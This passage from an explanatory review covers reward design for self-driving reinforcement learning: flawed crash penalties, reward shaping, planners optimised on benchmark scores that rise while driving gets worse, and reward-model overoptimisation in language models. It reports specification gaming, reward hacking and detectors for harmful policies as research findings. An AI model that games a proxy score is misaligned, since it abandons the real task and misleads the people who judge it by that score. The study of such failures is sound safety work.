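With a penalty of 1,500, a crash is worth −1,000 and arrival is worth 1,000, so p is 0.5. At that point the car completes one 1 km drive for every drive that ends in a crash after half a kilometre, so it travels 1.5 km per collision. Any car that crashes less often than that gets more reward, on average, by driving than by staying parked.

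If each metre adds 1 point and each collision subtracts P points, the car's total reward is zero when it averages P metres per collision. A designer who wants at least 500,000 km between collisions therefore needs a penalty of about 5 × 10⁸ points.

Only the crowd and junction tasks passed the earlier comparison, and their indifference points are 1.02 km and 0.11 km per collision. As a human benchmark, the reviewers multiplied the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37 to account for drunkenness. By this rough estimate, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager and still count as acceptable under even the stricter reward function. None of the nine reward functions set a safety standard higher than the drunk teenager's driving.

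The crowd task's result depends on how the reviewers scored the parked car. They penalized it for the full 120-second time limit, which gave it −120 points. If they had treated the car as never entering the task and scored it 0, the reward function would have the opposite fault of ranking a parked car above even a perfect drive, because it contains only penalties. The seven reward functions that rank a crash above a parked car would still do so if the parked car scored 0.

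### Would a heavily penalised car ever move?

One objection is that a car still learning to drive crashes often, so a realistic collision penalty would teach it to stay parked, and it would get no more practice. By the shortcut above, a car that crashes every 300 metres scores better parked once the penalty exceeds 300 points. On this view, the published reward functions use small penalties to keep the learner moving.

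Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, the designer can specify the true penalty but begin training with a smaller one, raising it as the car improves. In the invented example, the penalty might start at 200 and rise to 4,000 once the car drives 5 km between collisions, eventually reaching the full 5 × 10⁸. A fixed penalty small enough for early training would be far too small for the finished car.

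This answers the objection in principle, but the reviewers had not tested it. They left it to future work to show that cars can learn from reward functions that pass the checks. Rare collisions would also make the results very noisy. A car that crashes once in 500,000 km has about a 2 per cent chance of crashing in a 10,000 km test, and a single crash would cancel the reward from 50 such tests.

### Paying for good habits

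Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used reward shaping and two more arguably did. Their reward functions gave the car reward for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or keeping its distance from other vehicles. These behaviours often accompany good driving, but each can be wrong in some situations.

A true objective can also conflict with safety. Saving fuel, for example, discourages acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But with correct weights, a trade-off between true objectives makes the drive better overall. Knox and colleagues point out that a shaping reward can lead the optimiser to make the drive worse overall to get more of the rewarded behaviour. They add that impact penalties, which were proposed to prevent side effects, may have the same problem.

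The standard warning is the simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. On a circle 20 metres across, the bicycle would earn reward for getting up to 20 metres closer during half of each lap, then ride away again without penalty.

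Charging the bicycle for moving away would have made each lap worth nothing. Potential-based shaping applies this idea to any task. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for situations that seem closer to success. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a trajectory of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

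$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the agent started, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999.

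The condition about endings matters for cars. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is the number of metres covered so far. A car that crashes after 500 metres has collected 500 points of shaping reward, but its potential then drops to zero and it loses them all. A car that arrives after 1,000 metres also loses its 1,000 points, so the true reward has to include something for arriving. The town reward function that gives points for distance resembles this scheme without the final deduction, so a crashed car keeps its 500 points.

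Potential-based shaping cannot correct a bad true reward, and it does not guarantee that training will find the best policy. It also requires the designer to write the true reward separately. The reviewers studied 10 papers closely, and eight of them used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy, and only two acknowledged using it.

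### Tuning until the car drives well

The teams behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched what it did, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied. This process can remove obvious loopholes, but the resulting reward function may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads that the team used.

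*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a reward function that led a simulated car to crash on a road with only two other vehicles. Simple rules for finding difficult tests would have classified this scene as easy. A team that tuned its reward function in heavy traffic could easily miss this failure.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the practice in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has to stay fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

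They trained agents on 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked them by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The rank correlations were 0.04 to 0.12, so a function's success under one setting barely predicted its success under another. One function kept its agents fed at least four times as long with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

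The same researchers then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to design a reward function for the task. All but one added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn without it. The correct policy was optimal under 83 per cent of the final reward functions when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

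Many participants made the mistake of scoring each situation by how good it was in itself. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. An agent that does this gets 0.3 points at nearly every step, whereas one that walks to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way. A driving reward function that gives a small positive score for every second spent safely at a junction could keep a car there for the same reason.

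Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that with at least one of three standard algorithms, a rejected function did clearly better than the submitted one. The test is fairly easy to fail, because it required a gain of only four fed steps per 200-step episode and ignored the participant's own choice of algorithm. The grid world is also much simpler than driving. Still, a separate survey found that 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error on their latest reward function, and seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole.

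Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the learning version freely and judge the result by the version that states the problem. Knox and colleagues also accept changes to the true reward when watching the car has changed the designer's understanding of good driving.

### Has practice improved?

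The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same faults. Most of the papers it covers simply add up their reward terms, and those that weight the terms often set the weights by hand. Many apply the same penalty to a slow bump as to hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine leave out comfort, and none adapts the reward to the driving context. At least seven of the papers also appear in the Knox study, so the two reviews are not independent. But four of the nine papers without a comfort term date from 2022 or 2023.

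The review found no method for validating driving rewards except the eight checks, and considered some of those impractical to apply by hand. That is fair for the loophole check, since somebody has to find the loopholes first, but comparing how a reward function scores a crash and a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic.

*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a recent example from simulated highway driving. Its reward function penalizes getting dangerously close to other vehicles, which many older ones did not. It also gives up to 1 point per step for speed and 0.4 for a lane change, but deducts only 2 for a collision. Before the final rescaling, ten steps at top speed on an open road followed by a crash would earn 8 points. A car that never sets out would probably earn less, so the reward function would fail that comparison.

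The researchers also use a separate planner to restrict what the car may do, so safety does not depend on the reward alone. The car completed 100, 98 and 84 per cent of its one-minute runs in light, medium and dense traffic. With a simpler reward function, the success rate fell from 97.5 to 92.5 per cent in one of three other settings and from 92.5 to 85 per cent in another, but did not change in the densest. The extra terms apparently helped, but 16 failures in 100 minutes of dense traffic is far from acceptable on the road.

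Methods for checking rewards have advanced more clearly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses comparisons between two drives to measure how well a reward function's rankings match a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends this work from tuning rewards to learning them. The measure can't be more reliable than the preferences people provide.

Researchers have also automated the trial and error. A language model writes several reward functions, the software trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most successful one. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports measured failure rates for two such methods across 20 tasks for simulated robot hands. With one method, 10.4 per cent of the reward functions led to specification gaming and another 21.2 per cent gave the learner no useful signal. With the other, the figures were 4.7 and 12.6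 per cent. These rates may not apply to driving.

Many of these methods choose a reward function by its benchmark score, so any flaw in the score affects the choice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of the methods on simulated robots and finds that behaviour with a high score can be strange or harmful. Nine of 67 policies for a humanoid robot scored above 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both co-authors of the paper, but simple scripts confirmed that a robot could earn a similar reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place as by walking or crawling. In a care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

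## What happens when a driving planner is trained on its benchmark score?

A team training a driving planner can use a benchmark's score as the reward function instead of writing its own. NAVSIM's main score, PDMS, is convenient for this because the team can compute it for any four-second plan, including plans no human drove. An imitation loss gives the planner only one recorded path per scene to copy.

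Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, reported scores of about 84 out of 100 for several planners that learned from human driving, and 94.8 for the human drivers. The winner of their 2024 competition instead learned to predict how each of many candidate plans would score. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, reached 94.6 with DrivoR, a planner that learns to propose plans by imitation and then picks the one with the highest predicted score.

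Reinforcement learning also changes what the planner proposes. The planner produces a group of plans for one recorded scene, the scorer rates each one, and training makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely. If four plans score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.575 and the planner shifts towards the first two. The human driver's path does not affect this training unless the team adds a term for it.

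Dauner and colleagues had good evidence that PDMS ranks planners well. Across 151 planners, it agreed with closed-loop results better than a score based on distance from the human path did. The top three places in their competition also stayed the same when they gave the weighted terms equal weight. Neither result shows what happens when a planner is trained to get a high PDMS.

### What the score counts

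$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collision) | Whether the car hits something and is to blame | 0 for a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC (drivable-area compliance) | Whether the car stays on the road | 0 or 1 |
| EP (ego progress) | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner with perfect information could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
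| TTC (time to collision) | Whether the car would soon hit something if it kept its speed and heading | 0 or 1 |
| C (comfort) | Whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within limits | 0 or 1 |

A plan that passes every check and makes 80 per cent of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. If the same plan gets too close to another vehicle, it scores (4 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.5. If it leaves the road, it scores 0. The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes, and *S2Planner* (2026) notes that applying the formula to the averaged terms gives the wrong total.

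The human drivers lose points only for progress and, very rarely, comfort. They lose none on the other three checks partly because Dauner and colleagues discarded scenes in which the human scored below 0.8, and failing any of those checks guarantees a score below that. DrivoR almost matches the human total by making more progress (91.6 against 87.5), although it fails the time-to-collision check in about 3 per cent of scenes.

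The parked-car comparison that Knox and colleagues applied to hand-written reward functions also works here. A stationary car scores 7/12, or 0.58, when it could have moved. A car that makes full progress scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 if it hits another vehicle, so driving has the higher expected score unless more than five plans in twelve end in a collision. At 10 metres per second, a four-second plan covers 40 metres, so the two options break even at roughly one collision every 100 metres. Raising progress from 0.8 to 1 offsets collisions in one plan out of twelve. A planner still scores higher by avoiding a collision when it can, but when it can't, the score penalizes risk only lightly.

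PDMS also ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and it doesn't penalise a car for being hit from behind. The second version of NAVSIM therefore uses an extended score, EPDMS, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes out as:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TL} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{C} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

DDC checks that the car drives in the correct direction, and TL checks that it obeys traffic lights. LK, lane keeping, fails if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for about two seconds, except at junctions. EC, extended comfort, fails if the motion from two successive plans differs too much. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the score also waives a penalty if the human driver committed the same violation, for example by leaving the lane to pass a parked van.

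The full test has two stages. The planner plans first from the recorded scene and then from synthetic scenes that start from other positions. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the synthetic scenes that start closest to where the first plan ended count most, and that the benchmark multiplies the scores from the two stages. A planner that scores 0.9 in the first stage and 0.5 in the second gets 0.45.

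### The pull towards progress

Training a planner on PDMS can lower its PDMS for a while. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation-based planner on the score. Its progress score rose from 81.7 to 88.8, but collisions and road departures also increased, and PDMS fell from 87.8 to 85.7. They explain that driving further is the easiest part of the score to learn, so the planner learns it before it learns to do so safely.

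They then replaced PDMS with a reward for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and finishing near where the human did. A plan that left the road or hit a road user received zero reward. PDMS rose to 91.8 and the planner kept its progress. Training with this reward from the start gave a PDMS of only 89.7.

However, the version that scored 89.7 was safer on every check. It scored 99.1 for collisions and 97.3 for time to collision, compared with 98.6 and 95.5 for the winner, but only 81.5 for progress. Ye and colleagues also tried rewarding time to collision in the second stage, but left it out because the planner drove more safely but made less progress and had a lower PDMS. They used the benchmark to choose the reward, so it shaped the final planner even in the stage that did not train on it.

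*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. High-scoring plans tend to lie close to the limits of the pass-or-fail checks, since a plan scores higher by going further and loses nothing until it crosses a limit. The paper's planner generates plans to match a requested score. In a simple version, requesting a higher score made the results worse, because small errors carried the plans over the limits. Giving the planner the time to collision at each moment, instead of one pass or fail, helped correct this, as did adding a little noise to the scores during training.

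### Differences that do not change the score

Zhu and colleagues asked whether a higher score still indicates better driving after developers have optimised planners for it. They ran published planners from before and after optimisation on the same scenes, without retraining them. They also looked for differences in planned behaviour that don't show up in the score, which can happen when the scoring formula omits them, a pass-or-fail limit hides them, or the controller that follows the plan smooths them away.

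To test the effect of leaving a factor out of the score, they used driving direction, which has no weight in PDMS. They compared a path along the route with the same path shifted sideways by up to 3.5 metres, at the same speed. In 42 such pairs, both paths passed the collision and road checks, made nearly equal progress, and had the same results for time to collision and comfort. The shifted paths went an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet the average difference in score was only 0.00002. If direction had been a multiplier, as it is in EPDMS, the shifted paths would have scored about 0.80 lower.

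These pairs show that the score permits wrong-way driving, not that training produces it. The released planners provide that evidence:

| Planner, before and after reinforcement learning | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 to 0.905 | 0.980 to 0.967 | 0.860 to 0.802 | 0.50 to 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 to 0.903 | 0.980 to 0.974 | 0.857 to 0.832 | 0.64 to 1.56 |
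| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 to 0.905 | 0.987 to 0.985 | 0.863 to 0.851 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, v1 to v2 | 0.881 to 0.909 | 0.981 to 0.968 | 0.860 to 0.840 | 0.62 to 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 to 0.846 | 0.946 to 0.963 | 0.813 to 0.827 | 0.99 to 0.78 |

Heading jitter measures how much a planned path wavers from side to side. ReCogDrive-2B failed the lane-keeping check in 14 per cent of scenes before reinforcement learning and in 20 per cent afterwards. Both ReCogDrive planners and DiffusionDrive became slightly worse at keeping to the correct direction of travel. Qwen-Drive's change was small and could be due to chance.

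NoRD improved on all four measures in the table. It started with a much lower score, so it had more obvious errors to correct, and it can choose only from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving. The share of its plans that passed the collision and road checks rose from 82 to 92 per cent, while progress among the passing plans hardly changed. Its score therefore rose because it made fewer serious errors, as a designer would want.

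A pass-or-fail limit can hide differences between plans, as the comfort check does. Only 410 of 291,504 plans failed it, so it provided almost no information about smoothness for training. DiffusionDrive v2 generates 800 candidate plans per scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates with different amounts of jitter tied for the highest PDMS. On average, about 147 candidates shared first place.

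Zhu and colleagues also tested a planner called Plan-R1 on nuPlan. Reinforcement learning raised its average peak jerk along the direction of travel by 18 per cent, but its result on the comfort check barely changed. The increase in jerk looks like a minor drawback, because the new average of 0.9 metres per second cubed is far below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13, and the share of drives that stayed on the road rose from 94 to 98 per cent.

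The third kind of difference disappears before scoring. A planner outputs a series of future positions, and a standard tracking controller steers a simulated car along them as closely as it can. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much the benchmark score, PDMS, depends on smoothness by editing finished plans. Smoothing DiffusionDrive v2's planned positions removed at least 70 per cent of the jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. Evening out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans nearly halved their sharpest speed change but changed the score by only 0.0002. Training on the score therefore does little to favour smooth plans over jagged ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that the benchmark is not faulty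 merely because a controller makes a planner work well.

A broader score would catch only some of these problems. Both ReCogDrive planners still improved when the same plans were rescored with EPDMS, even though EPDMS includes lane keeping. Lane keeping has a weight of 2 out of 16, so a fall of 0.058 in it can lower the total by only about 0.007, which other improvements easily outweigh.

In the full two-stage test, the gains of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive were no longer distinguishable from zero, while NoRD's score rose from 0.178 to 0.257. In the first stage, successive plans from ReCogDrive-8B and Qwen-Drive were inconsistent far more often, which lowered their extended comfort scores from 0.77 to 0.20 and from 0.81 to 0.34, respectively.

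### The same planners with a different controller

On the road, a planner replaces each plan long before finishing it. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the planners in a simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves. Each drive lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second. The 288 scenes came from a set in which another planner had often failed. Other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

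The researchers executed the plans in two ways. With tracking, a controller and a simple model of a car followed each plan approximately. With playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to where the plan put it half a second later, at the planned speed. The scenes, the scoring and each planner's first plan were the same in both.

| Planner | PDMS with tracking | Change | PDMS with playback | Change |
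|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 to 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 to 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 to 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 to 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 to 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 to 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 to 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 to 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 to 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 to 0.854 | +0.093 |

The first four rows compare planners before and after reinforcement learning. TOAD leaves DrivoR's network unchanged and searches for a higher-scoring plan while driving. With tracking, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before reinforcement learning and 27 afterwards, but with playback the number rose from 26 to 111.

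Qwen-Drive's speed records suggest how this happened. Suppose a plan has the car accelerate from 5 to 7 metres per second in the first half second and then slow to 6. Playback carries out only the acceleration, and the next plan starts from 7 and accelerates again. In an earlier set of playback drives, 83 per cent of the optimised planner's plans had the car slow down between half a second and one second ahead. But the next plan's speed for that later moment was, on average, 2.2 metres per second higher than the previous plan's. In one drive, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and ran off the road at a junction.

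With tracking, this upward revision averaged only about 0.6 metres per second. When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds, switching from tracking to playback changed the optimised planner's score by only −0.005. The damage therefore seems to require repeated planning.

Tracking is the more realistic method, since a real car has inertia and cannot follow a plan perfectly. These planners would not necessarily run off the road. But a real car's controller will also differ from the benchmark's, and an ordinary car can accelerate from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds. A team that changes the controller would need to repeat the safety tests.

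The experiment shows that changing how the plan was executed reversed the gain, but not which part of the planned motion was responsible. Zhu and colleagues say it does not prove that training selected behaviour the controller was hiding. In the ordinary test, Qwen-Drive's simulated path even stayed closer to its plan after reinforcement learning. A fixed set of human paths may have protected NoRD, and penalties for straying from the original plan may have protected TOAD, but nobody has tested this by removing either safeguard.

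It is also unclear how far PDMS itself contributed. The largest reversal came from Qwen-Drive, which was trained on a modified version of the score that gave progress a weight of 6 and time to collision a weight of 4, and added a reward for staying close to the human path. The matched comparison covers one released version of each planner, in short and unusually difficult scenes, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary driving.

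### When only the start of a plan counts

Some of the same researchers found another reversal when they adapted a published planner to a new vehicle and city (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Benchmark*). They first trained it to imitate local human driving, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score on a version of EPDMS with extra traffic rules. The reward judged each four-second plan as a whole, but in the closed-loop test the car carried out about half a second of each plan before making a new one.

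Reinforcement learning raised the open-loop score from 0.784 to 0.809, but the share of successful closed-loop drives fell from 84.4 to 78.1 per cent and collisions rose from 7.8 to 12.2 per cent. The original planner, before any local training, succeeded in 82.2 per cent of closed-loop drives.

The researchers traced part of the problem to the start of the plan. When they kept the camera images fixed and varied only the car's speed, the planner's plans began faster than the car was moving. The difference was 0.18 metres per second for the original planner, 0.64 after imitation and 0.70 after reinforcement learning. This hardly matters in a single plan, but in closed loop the car speeds up again with every new plan. Making the start of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster changed the reward by less than 0.001 on average.

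This explains why the reward failed to correct the excess speed. It explains the additional collisions less well, because imitation had already caused most of the excess speed and reinforcement learning added only 0.06 metres per second. The fall in success also amounts to about six of the 90 test drives. The researchers had chosen half of the 90 because the original planner failed in them.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the recorded images but let the car's speed follow from its own plans, and they rewarded the resulting drive instead of the single plan. Success rose to 94.4 per cent, or 95.2 per cent when they also rewarded the planner for starting each plan at a speed typical of human drivers. The open-loop score was then 0.785, almost the same as after imitation, so the benchmark would not have shown the improvement.

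On NAVSIM itself, the same reinforcement learning on whole plans raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3 to 89.6 per cent. The way a planner carries out its plans therefore does not always make driving worse when the score improves.

### Changing a score before training on it

In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits in the formula for the Rater Feedback Score from Waymo's dataset before an optimiser could find them, and identified two.

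The standard score checks a plan's position only after 3 and 5 seconds, so a planner could swerve in between without lowering its score, as long as it was back in place at those two moments. Lu and colleagues therefore check the position at every second from 1 to 5.

The standard score also counts only the best match among the raters' reference paths, so a planner can learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. The training version instead adds up the matches with all the references, using weights that depend only on the raters' marks:

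$$\text{score at one moment} = \sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\; y_p\, d_p$$

Here y_p is the mark for reference p, and d_p measures how closely the plan matches it, with 1 for a full match. A higher τ gives more weight to the reference with the best mark. Changing the plan can change d_p but not the weights.

This repair removes the exploit but makes the reward less accurate about acceptable alternatives. Suppose the raters gave 9 to passing an obstacle on the left and 8 to passing it on the right, and τ is 1. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, so a plan that fully matches the left path and is far from the right one scores 6.6. The equivalent plan on the right scores only 2.2, although the raters thought it nearly as good.

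Lu and colleagues trained on 338 driving sequences and kept 100 for testing. Their planner's standard score rose from 7.70 to 8.21 on the test sequences. It rose more over the full set, from 7.37 to 8.63, which suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the training sequences. The standard score also cannot show whether the repair prevented swerving, because it still covers only two moments.

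### Reward hacking or failed transfer?

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, an optimised planner has hacked its reward if it drives worse than a base policy, which here is naturally the imitation-trained planner that reinforcement learning started from. Whether it drives worse depends on the measure used in place of the true objective.

Researchers drew the wrong-way paths by hand and no optimiser chose them, so they are not reward hacking. They do prove that PDMS is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because the score can rise while a driver would say the driving got worse. Ye and colleagues' first training stage is not reward hacking either, because the optimiser had not yet raised even the score, which fell along with safety.

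ReCogDrive's poorer lane keeping fits the definition of a negative side effect, because PDMS omits lane keeping, which got worse while the planner improved on what PDMS includes. It is unclear whether the planner drives worse overall, because it also stays on the road more often in that test.

The reversals with playback are failures of transfer, because the gain was real with the tracking controller but disappeared when the plans were executed differently, even though the scoring formula was the same. If the intended vehicle executed plans as playback does, the result would also count as reward hacking, because the optimised planners would score well in the original test but drive worse than their imitation-trained versions.

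The adapted planner in *Beyond the Benchmark* is the best candidate for reward hacking. If closed-loop success stands in for the true objective, reinforcement learning improved the proxy but left the planner worse than both the imitation-trained version and the original. The planner did this without a bizarre manoeuvre like the boat's circles. Its four-second plans scored well, but the car drove only the first half second of each.

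## Does a more capable learner do more harm with the same flawed objective?

A more capable learner is better at finding behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores higher than it should. It is also better at doing the intended job. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to keep the flawed objective the same and change only the learner.

Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training neural networks of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards for simulated tasks. The number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of them it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, along with a change in behaviour.

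### The car that stopped merging

One of the sudden changes occurred in the motorway simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused. The trained network sets the acceleration of a car on a slip road, and its objective uses average speed as a proxy for commute time.

A car controlled by a small network merged onto the motorway, and the traffic slowed slightly to let it in. Large networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the other drivers no longer had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never arrived.

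Suppose 19 cars are driving along the motorway at 30 metres per second. If the automated car merges, all 20 cars average 28. If it stops, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5, so stopping earns more reward. With N cars on the motorway at speed v, stopping earns more reward whenever merging would bring the average more than v/(N + 1) below v, which is 1.5 metres per second here. On a busier motorway, a smaller slowdown is enough to favour stopping. Over a 3-kilometre trip, stopping saves each of the 19 other drivers about seven seconds but leaves the automated car stranded.

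The small networks merged and showed no milder form of the stopping behavior, so anyone extrapolating from their results would have expected larger networks to merge more smoothly. Stopping briefly probably doesn't increase this reward, since a car that waits ten seconds and then merges lowers the average speed while it waits and still disturbs the traffic afterwards. Checking the proxy against the true reward would not have helped much either, because Pan and colleagues found that the two were strongly correlated in most of their cases.

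They therefore proposed a detection task in which a monitor is given one trusted policy with moderate performance and must decide whether another policy is harmful. Their simple detectors measured how differently the two policies chose actions and flagged large differences. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one version of the task, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The detectors could not distinguish policies that acted differently because they were worse from those that did so because they were better.

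Network size was only one of the capabilities that the researchers varied:

| Increase in capability | Setting | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | The video game Riverraid, with too small a penalty for jerky flying | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| More precise control of acceleration | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| More testing for infections | Epidemic policy | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

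The last two rows are awkward for anyone who monitors training by its score, because the score hardly moved while the true reward fell.

### When more capability did no harm

In four of the nine cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward. One of these proxies gave too little weight to acceleration in traffic, and another gave too little weight to health in the epidemic. The other two were for Riverraid, a game in which a plane flies along a river and scores points. One rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them more points in the ordinary game. However, some agents found a loophole in this proxy, a bug that held the plane still at the start while the simulation went on.

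The other Riverraid proxy, in the table's first row, was harmless as the network grew but harmful when training ran longer, so testing a reward function against one kind of capability does not show that it is safe with others.

One of the five harmful cases is also debatable, because a health minister might have considered the result an improvement. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included a penalty for the political damage of imposing restrictions before people could see a reason for them.

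### Optimising a learned reward

Developers of language models often learn the objective from human preferences, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, optimised language models against these smaller models, and recorded the gold model's scores for the language models' answers.

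They tried two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The alternative is reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score R followed these curves:

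$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the first curve, α is the early gain per unit of distance and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the score peaks at a distance of 2 and the entire gain is lost at 4. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

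Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline milder, and a larger language model did not make it worse. The 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and its proxy score exceeded its gold score by almost the same amount. This differs from the merging case, perhaps because both language models could already write decent answers before optimisation, whereas Pan and colleagues' networks had to learn everything from the flawed reward.

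*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve also fits methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so a weaker learner can be more vulnerable if the exploit is simple enough.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. In a simplified model, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly

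$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true reward between answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The logarithm makes feedback expensive. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful K and raises the possible gain by only 41 per cent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M fitted the results closely.

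### Language models that cheat on their tasks

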